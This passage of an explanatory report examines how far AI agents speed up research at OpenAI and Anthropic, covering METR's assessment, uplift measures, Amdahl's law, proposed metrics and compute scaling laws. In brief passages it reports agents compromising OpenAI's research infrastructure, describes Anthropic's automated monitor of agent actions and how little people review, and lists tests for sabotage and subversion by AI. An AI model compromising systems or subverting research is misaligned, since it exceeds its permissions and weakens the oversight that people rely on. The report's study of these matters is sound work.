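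This definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Judging by OpenAI's own data, AI systems still seem to need plenty of help. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention, and more complex tasks needed more steering. A job of several days presumably needs at least as much help.

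The success rate therefore measures a person and an agent together. The word "intern" still fits, since human interns need steering too. Anthropic applies a stricter rule to its own sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent needed no corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, Anthropic's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model again judged the sessions.

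OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is sensible for a measure of coding, but it removes many of the cases that matter most in research, where it is often hard to know whether a result is right. Agents did worst on such work in the outside tests.

The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical about OpenAI's progress. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the company's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat, whereas OpenAI describes success on its researchers' tasks as generally rising. Such charts can hide improvement, because researchers hand over harder work as agents get better. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this. A flat line would still count against the claim that each new model takes over a much larger part of research.

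OpenAI's researchers use agents far more than they used to. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. One researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 a day. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The figures for researchers include managers and infrastructure staff.

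eWeek reads the 3.1 figure as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, and warns against treating it as the number of people they could replace. An agent can spend an hour on something an expert would settle in five minutes, or finish a day's work in that hour. OpenAI has also reported that inference for internal coding, as a share of its research compute, grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less. Without the starting figure, the growth doesn't reveal how much of OpenAI's research compute the agents now use.

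Some of OpenAI's simpler evidence is more persuasive because it doesn't rely on estimates. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. OpenAI staff say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

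Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026. The cause is harder to identify, because OpenAI's computing power had grown a great deal over the same period and would have allowed more experiments anyway.

### What people still do

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its usage records are consistent with this. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produce into the categories on Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. Planning takes few words as well as few hours, so measuring text understates its importance, as measuring hours does.

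Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which its staff are still better than AI at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Choosing what to work on has become harder now that the work is easier to carry out, because employees working with Claude come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

People also allocate the compute, as OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 show. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it further restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

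In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. People had stopped one line of research, and researchers quickly moved most of the freed chips to other work.

Review and approval are the part of the human role under the most strain. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system later reviews the records and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Staff may approve research results, but they see almost none of the steps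 that led to them.

Anthropic also disclosed that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the company's compute for AI R&D, and about 12 per cent of the compute for the AI-driven part of that R&D. One week is too short to establish a pattern.

### Whether the research has sped up

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have stronger security and monitoring by then. Its August 2026 risk report concluded that its models had not reached that threshold, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic's next estimates came closer, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, cites them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5,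 the technical document published with the model, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic had by then invited METR to examine the claim. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about fifteen key employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

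The main evidence that METR could publish is a series of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models from 2026, which finished training between July and October. Although they raise the estimate only slightly, they are important evidence about whether progress has sped up. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old pace. The internal models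 make that argument hard to defend, but the public can't test them.

The confidence interval extends well below and well above two, so it's unclear from the scores whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. But METR judged that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

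METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Anthropic's computing power kept growing, and that growth may account for much of the ordinary rate of progress. The increase in that rate needs another explanation. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the increase but can't explain why it lasted.

METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. On the simplest reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

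The first months of the acceleration are harder to credit to AI. Progress sped up from about October 2025, but on Anthropic's index Claude still led less than 1 per cent of the research in February 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and that it has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. So the 80 per cent figure, if it is right, applies to the autumn of 2026 and not to the whole year.

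Anthropic's employees estimate a much larger effect. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold rise in output. By October, the average in informal Slack polls was about twelvefold for people using the best internal model, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the Slack answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already warned that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

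The benchmark index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling is a return to normal.

The amount that METR had to leave out is a more serious problem for outside readers. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

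There are still reasons to give METR's judgement some weight. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models and credit for using them. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic's analysis in the following weeks.

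METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI says that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research but expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code and the number of experiments. In a later post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published perplexity scores for its models and urged other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. If several companies reported perplexity on the same text, outsiders could compare their pace of progress, but they would still have to work out how much of each improvement came from research by AI systems, how much from research by people and how much from more computing power.

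## How to measure the share of research done by AI

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026 and led 26 per cent of its AI research and engineering in August. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. These figures measure different things, namely code written, work led and contribution to acceleration, so people who treat different ones as the share of Anthropic's research done by AI can disagree widely.

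### Six shares of one laboratory

The table gives hypothetical figures for a laboratory in which ten researchers and their agents work for a month. It shows six measures of AI's share of that month's research, all of which could be true at once.

| AI's share of | In this laboratory | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 90% of new lines of code | Code records that show who or what wrote each line | Long-winded and useless code counts in full |
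| Tasks | 60% of completed tasks | A task list with a record of who did each one | The answer depends on how finely someone divides the work |
| Working hours | 67%, or 3,200 agent hours against 1,600 human hours | Agent logs and staff timesheets | An agent's hour and a person's hour are different amounts of work |
| Decisions | 8%, or 2 of 25 | A log of choices about what to try, trust and scale up | AI may shape decisions that people formally make |
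| Spending | 10%, or $200,000 of $2 million | Accounts that separate agents from experiments and wages | The share moves with the price of computing |
| Progress | 36% of the results would not have happened without AI | An estimate of the same month without AI | Nobody can observe that month |

The amount of code a laboratory writes is easy to count but is a poor guide to what it achieves. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic checks on other companies' code. Across 28 million runs of these checks, throughput rose by 59 per cent, but the median team's throughput on its main branch, the version of the code that goes into products, fell by 7 per cent. A count of lines would have shown only the increase. These are ordinary software teams, and AI may not be the only cause of the changes.

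The shares of tasks and hours depend heavily on how they are counted. If AI fixes twenty small bugs, a manager can list them as twenty tasks or as one. Running two copies of an agent on the same problem and keeping the better answer doubles the agent's hours but adds little to the work done. The spending share also depends on prices. If the price of running agents halved, their share of the laboratory's budget would fall from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, even though they were doing the same work.

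Decisions are hard to credit to either people or AI because an AI can do most of the thinking before a person approves the result. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff, for each important decision, whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They warn that researchers may understate AI's involvement to protect their reputations.

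The share of progress is closest to what most people want to know, but the shares for AI and people can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose the month's best result needed both a researcher's idea and an agent's code. If either had been missing, there would have been no result, so both get full credit under this measure. The 36 per cent for AI therefore doesn't leave 64 per cent for people, whose share could be as high as 100 per cent because the laboratory might have produced nothing without them.

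A single survey can produce two very different shares. In 2025, Anthropic staff reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50 per cent. If the productivity estimate was right, only a third of their output depended on Claude.

### Why a large share can bring a small gain

Amdahl's law relates the share of work that AI speeds up to the gain in productivity. If AI makes tasks that take up a fraction *p* of research time *s* times faster, the same research takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the original time. The productivity gain is 1 divided by that number.

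Suppose coding is 40 per cent of research time and agents make it ten times faster. In a 40-hour week, the 16 hours of coding shrink to 1.6 and the other 24 hours stay the same, so the week's work takes 25.6 hours. Research labour becomes 40/25.6 = 1.56 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, research labour would be only 40/24 = 1.67 times as productive.

In the hypothetical laboratory, AI makes the researchers 1.56 times as productive, so without it they would have done 64 per cent as much. AI's share is the remaining 36 per cent. This calculation assumes that results rise in proportion to labour productivity, which overstates AI's share because experiments also need computing power.

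Once a laboratory's agents code quickly, the range of work they can do matters far more than their speed. Making coding a hundred times faster instead of ten times raises the overall gain only from 1.56 to 1.66. If coding stayed ten times faster but the agents also sped up another 40 per cent of the work tenfold, such as running experiments and analysing the results, the gain would rise to 3.57.

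The law also makes a high share hard to interpret. If AI did 90 per cent of the original work instantly, research labour would be 10 times as productive. At 95 per cent it would be 20 times, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own metrics. Research could be almost fully automated and still be held up while people set its direction. Automating that last activity could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measured share.

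### When people change what they do

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they tend to do more of whatever tasks AI speeds up. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift, the factor by which AI raises output. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work people did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they choose now that they have it. Uplift in value is the increase in what the work is worth.

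METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer still spends four hours on them but now finishes eight. The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 per cent. The new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50 per cent. If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between these two figures and depends on how well extra pull requests can make up for a shortage of documents.

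With a tenfold speedup, the gap is much wider. If the researchers in the 40-hour week still code for 16 hours, they produce ten times as much code, and the week's work would have taken 184 hours without AI. The uplift on new tasks is 4.6, compared with 1.56 on old tasks. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula, the gain in value is 10 to the power of 0.4, or about 2.5. A company could truthfully report any of these three figures for the same agents and staff.

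METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR's own staff, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Such work may be useful, but it is worth much less than the hours it would have taken without AI.

Kwa mainly tries to work out Anthropic's uplift from the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and code was useful only in fixed proportion to other work. Then code output could at most have doubled, because researchers freed from coding could at most double their other work. An eightfold rise means either that the proportion changed or that much of the new code is unlike the old.

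Kwa assumes at first that the code is comparable. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift in value of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, since Kwa gets 2.75 if it substitutes poorly and 2.91 if it substitutes well. With poor substitution, people will have moved their time out of coding, so coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, and people use the time saved to get more of their other work done. With good substitution, people will have moved their time into coding, so a speedup of about five times is enough.

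The estimate is less certain than the agreement between these figures suggests. The formula gives 2.3 if coding took 40 per cent of the time before AI, rather than half. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, those allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Allowing also for AI speeding up important code less than unimportant code gives an uplift of about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and other METR staff disagree with it.

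### Fourteen metrics

No single figure gives AI's share of research. Chan and colleagues therefore propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track together, and assess how easy each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

| Group | Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on AI research tests | High | Low |
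| Experimental | Comparison of people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
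| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | Researchers' time by activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI's work, by level of oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
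| Organisational | Compute by use | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisational | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisational | Actions AI may take, with the approval each needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Test scores and staff surveys are the easiest metrics to collect and share, and companies already publish plenty of both. Organisational records are more sensitive, but they would give better evidence of how much research AI does.

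Comparison trials give the same task to people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. If AI does best by itself, the company could probably automate more of that kind of work. If the mixed team does best, people still add something, but it's unclear what unless the trial specifies how they work with the AI. They might review everything the AI does, for example, or take half the tasks and never look at the other half. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and the choice of tasks can decide the outcome, since well-defined problems favour AI and ambiguous ones favour teams that include people.

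Unlike comparison trials, which show what AI could do, records of how researchers spend their time show what has changed in practice. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen. A shift in researchers' time from designing experiments and writing code to directing agents and checking their work would be strong evidence of automation. Many staff would dislike the software, and it would miss ideas that come to someone on a walk. It also wouldn't show whether an hour of review was careful.

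Time records would also help show how much AI raises productivity. Cunningham (2025) shows that an estimate based on how people divided their time only before AI, or only now, can be too high or too low, depending on how well tasks substitute for one another. Comparing records from both periods would show how well they substitute and help test Kwa's assumptions. At Anthropic, researchers who once spent half their time coding would now spend about 17 per cent of their time on it if code is a poor substitute for other work, and about 83 per cent if it is a good one. But companies that kept no such records before agents arrived have to rely on people's memories for the earlier period.

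The number of researchers is easier to find out but harder to interpret. A fall would suggest that AI is replacing people, unless the company had run short of money. A rise wouldn't show the opposite, because when AI can do most but not all of a job, the remaining human work becomes more valuable and the company may hire more people to do it. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the gap between the most and least productive researchers, which could widen if some people get much more out of agents than others.

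Compute records show how much goes to training, experiments, internal agents and customers. A growing company uses more compute for all of these, so Chan and colleagues recommend comparing the inference compute used inside the company with the inference compute used to serve customers. If internal use grows much faster, the company is probably automating more of its work. The comparison can mislead, because a more efficient model does the same work with less compute.

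The capital share is the fraction of research spending that goes to compute. If a company spends $700 million on compute for research and $300 million on everything else, mostly wages, its capital share is 70 per cent. As agents take over work from people, the share should rise. But if the company doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 82 per cent even if agents do no more of the work. The capital share is much more useful with a breakdown of what the compute was for.

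Permission lists set out what AI may do and what approval it needs. They could cover whether an agent can change a product's code, start a training run, release a model or open sensitive data. They are the best available objective record of AI's share of decisions. Practice can differ from the rules, because staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A company should therefore also record how often staff refuse requests and how long they spend reviewing each one.

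### What trials find and what people report

METR's 2025 trial measured whether AI saved time instead of asking people whether it did. METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code is public. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own projects, mostly jobs of an hour or two, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which recreates most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

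In a trial of developers who knew their own code extremely well, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and its developers were unusually familiar with their code, so it is weak evidence about today's agents at an AI company. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping or slowing them down, even just after finishing the work.

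METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4 per cent (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

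METR's trial of how much AI speeds up developers' work ran into a problem: many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants told METR that they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another never completed any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

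*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speedup of about 20 per cent, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high estimate. If that is roughly right, the missing data hid a real gain, but one far short of doubling developers' speed.

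Because trials had become difficult, METR (2026) also examined 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff had done with agents in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each job would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another. The estimates cover only work that people chose to give to an agent, so they are close to the uplift on new tasks, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

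In its largest survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separate questions about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's ranking of the three uplifts predicts this difference if people judge speed by their present tasks.

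Even the value figures are probably too high. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It found public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

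The survey also asked about the past, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown. The survey respondents and trial participants were different groups, and the respondents may have had better uses for AI. But if people overestimate AI's past effect by that much, their estimates of its present effect may be inflated too.

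The median estimate in Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff was that AI made them about four times as productive, twice the top of METR's range. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected in April 2026 that Anthropic hadn't explained what this meant. It could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times faster at everything. It could also mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is a smaller gain because adding people doesn't always get a job done sooner. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a poor measure of AI's value if much of that work was only worth doing because AI made it quick.

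In June, Anthropic explained that it had asked how much more people produced with AI on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This is close to uplift on old tasks, the most conservative of METR's three measures. It is a good question, but Amdahl's law makes the answer, a fourfold increase, hard to believe. For output on the same work to quadruple, AI must have eliminated three quarters of the time it used to take. If AI makes the tasks it is used for ten times faster, those tasks must have taken up 83 per cent of that time, which means they include much more than coding. Many respondents were probably thinking instead of how long their present work would take without AI. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

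Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times. It also disagreed sharply with Anthropic about how much a given uplift would speed up AI progress. Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview suggested that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what Anthropic had observed. Redwood Research estimated that an uplift of about five would be enough, if it meant that employees did everything five times faster. The two may disagree only because they were measuring different things.

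For researchers at a leading AI company in the first half of 2026, an uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 seems more plausible than the trials' small gains or the poll's fourfold gain. The trials lost many of the heaviest users and mostly tested older tools, and the poll relied on quick estimates of something people judge badly. But nobody has run a trial inside a frontier AI company, and the models of late 2026 are more capable.

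### Measures that would work together

A small set of measures could answer most of the question if companies recorded them all for the same teams over the same months.

| Measure | What it would show | Who could collect it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements adopted in new models, with the source of each | Whether AI contributes ideas and designs as well as code | The company | Outside evaluators who trace a random sample |
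| Researchers' time by activity, now and before agents | What AI has replaced and what people do instead | The company, with software from an independent group | The same group, through interviews |
| Compute and spending by use | Whether agents are taking a larger part of the research budget | The company's finance and computing teams | Auditors, or a government under confidentiality |
| Permissions and high-stakes decisions | Which work would stop without people | The company | Evaluators who compare the rules with actual approvals |
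| A controlled trial on real projects | How much slower the work would be without AI | The company and outside researchers | The outside researchers, who would hold the data |

The record of improvements matters most because it counts advances. Cunningham and colleagues include the share of advances that AI produces in the data they request. Someone would still have to decide who deserves credit when a person suggests an idea and an agent makes it work. Recording the two contributions separately would be better than dividing the credit by a formula.

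Surveys are easy enough to repeat every few months alongside these measures, but they need better questions. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing answers from managers or productivity specialists over those from the people doing the work. Redwood Research would rather hear from a few employees who have thought hard about what uplift means than from a representative sample. A company could easily use both Redwood's approach, which is better for estimating the level of uplift, and a fixed sample, which is better for detecting change.

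Outside checks would catch honest mistakes as well as exaggeration. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The survey was small enough for one answer to matter, and readers of the published report could not have noticed the error. Chan and colleagues point out that companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation. They suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets but hide whether one company was far ahead of the rest.

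The controlled trial would be the hardest to run. Many researchers would object to losing their AI agents, and some are out of practice. One Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June essay had not written any code for about five months. If such a person worked without AI for two weeks, the trial would measure lost skill and disrupted habits as well as the value of AI.

A company with a new internal model could test its effect on research without taking away any tool that researchers already have. It could give the model to a random half of its research teams two months before the others, and outside researchers could compare the two groups' results without knowing which group had the model first. The trial would measure the gain over the previous model, not AI's whole contribution to research, but the gain from each new model determines whether that contribution is growing.

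## How spending on chips and data centres produces more capable models

A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers, the computers that hold the AI chips, account for 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership. Companies keep building these data centres, even as AI agents take over more of the research, because models have improved fairly predictably as the amount of computation behind them has grown.

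### From a dollar to a better model

Suppose a company rents H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power, for $2.50 an hour each. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data or other chips. At 40 per cent of its top speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, or nearly 6 × 10^17 per dollar.

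The company uses these operations to train a model on text split into tokens. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, to make the right token more likely. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more. Training therefore takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this formula, that took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $1 million at the rate above.

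The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It equals the logarithm of perplexity, the measure OpenAI has begun to publish. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never completely predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit.

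Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original constants were inaccurate, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The table uses these values to calculate the effect of more compute, starting from Chinchilla and splitting each increase equally between parameters and tokens.

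| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Cost at the rate above | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.082 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

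Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that a developer can still avoid. The first lowers total loss by 0.053, while the second costs ten times as much and lowers it by only 0.035. The exact figures are uncertain because the standard error of B is more than half of B, but diminishing returns follow from the form of the law.

A fall of 0.053 in the loss raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token only from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. But *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the lower the loss already is, the more a further reduction improves scores on practical tests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. It estimated that ten times as much training compute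 makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

A model's performance also depends on how a company divides its compute between model size and training text. Earlier research had advised putting most of any increase into a bigger model, and DeepMind's Gopher followed that pattern, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it did better across a wide range of tests. Calculated with the corrected constants, the better split lowered the loss by about 0.026, half as much as a tenfold increase in compute would.

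The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. It leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters, so a company that expects many customers may do better with a smaller model trained on more text. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* tested a small model at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the model's loss was still falling, though each further gain took far more text.

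### Compute after pre-training

The scaling law describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In 2024 developers began to put much more effort into the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to attempt each problem many times. On a hard programming task, each attempt may run to thousands of tokens and yield only one piece of information, which is whether the code passed its tests.

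Models trained this way, beginning with OpenAI's o1, also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A developer can therefore improve the answer to a hard question by using more compute on that question, without training a larger model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Chinchilla would have to process 4.2 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. That is 8.4 billion answers of 500 tokens each, or 420 million answers of 10,000 tokens each, which is more typical of a model that reasons at length.

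Companies haven't published how they now divide their compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much inference compute goes to research. Chip designs give some indication of the split. Google used to sell one main line of AI chips for everything, but its newest generation has separate designs for training and inference, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*.

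### Why training compute has grown so fast

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and that the compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, about 850 times as many as Chinchilla.

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018. Each year, developers of the largest models used about 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, ran them for 1.5 times as long, and had chips 1.4 times as fast. In proportional terms, more chips account for two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for about a quarter.

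Longer runs also cost more, because a company pays for its chips for as long as it uses them. Counting both the additional chips and the longer runs, chip-hours grow about 2.6-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method and estimates a similar annual rise in the cost of training, 2.4-fold. Higher spending therefore explains roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute, and better chips explain the rest.

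Developers can't keep lengthening their training runs. By the time a model that takes a year to train comes out, its methods and chips are a year old, so beyond a certain length a company would do better to start later with newer ones. Epoch AI expects this could slow the growth of training compute after 2027, unless developers compensate with even more chips. If the other two trends continued unchanged, growth would drop to about 2.4-fold a year.

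### What better hardware contributes

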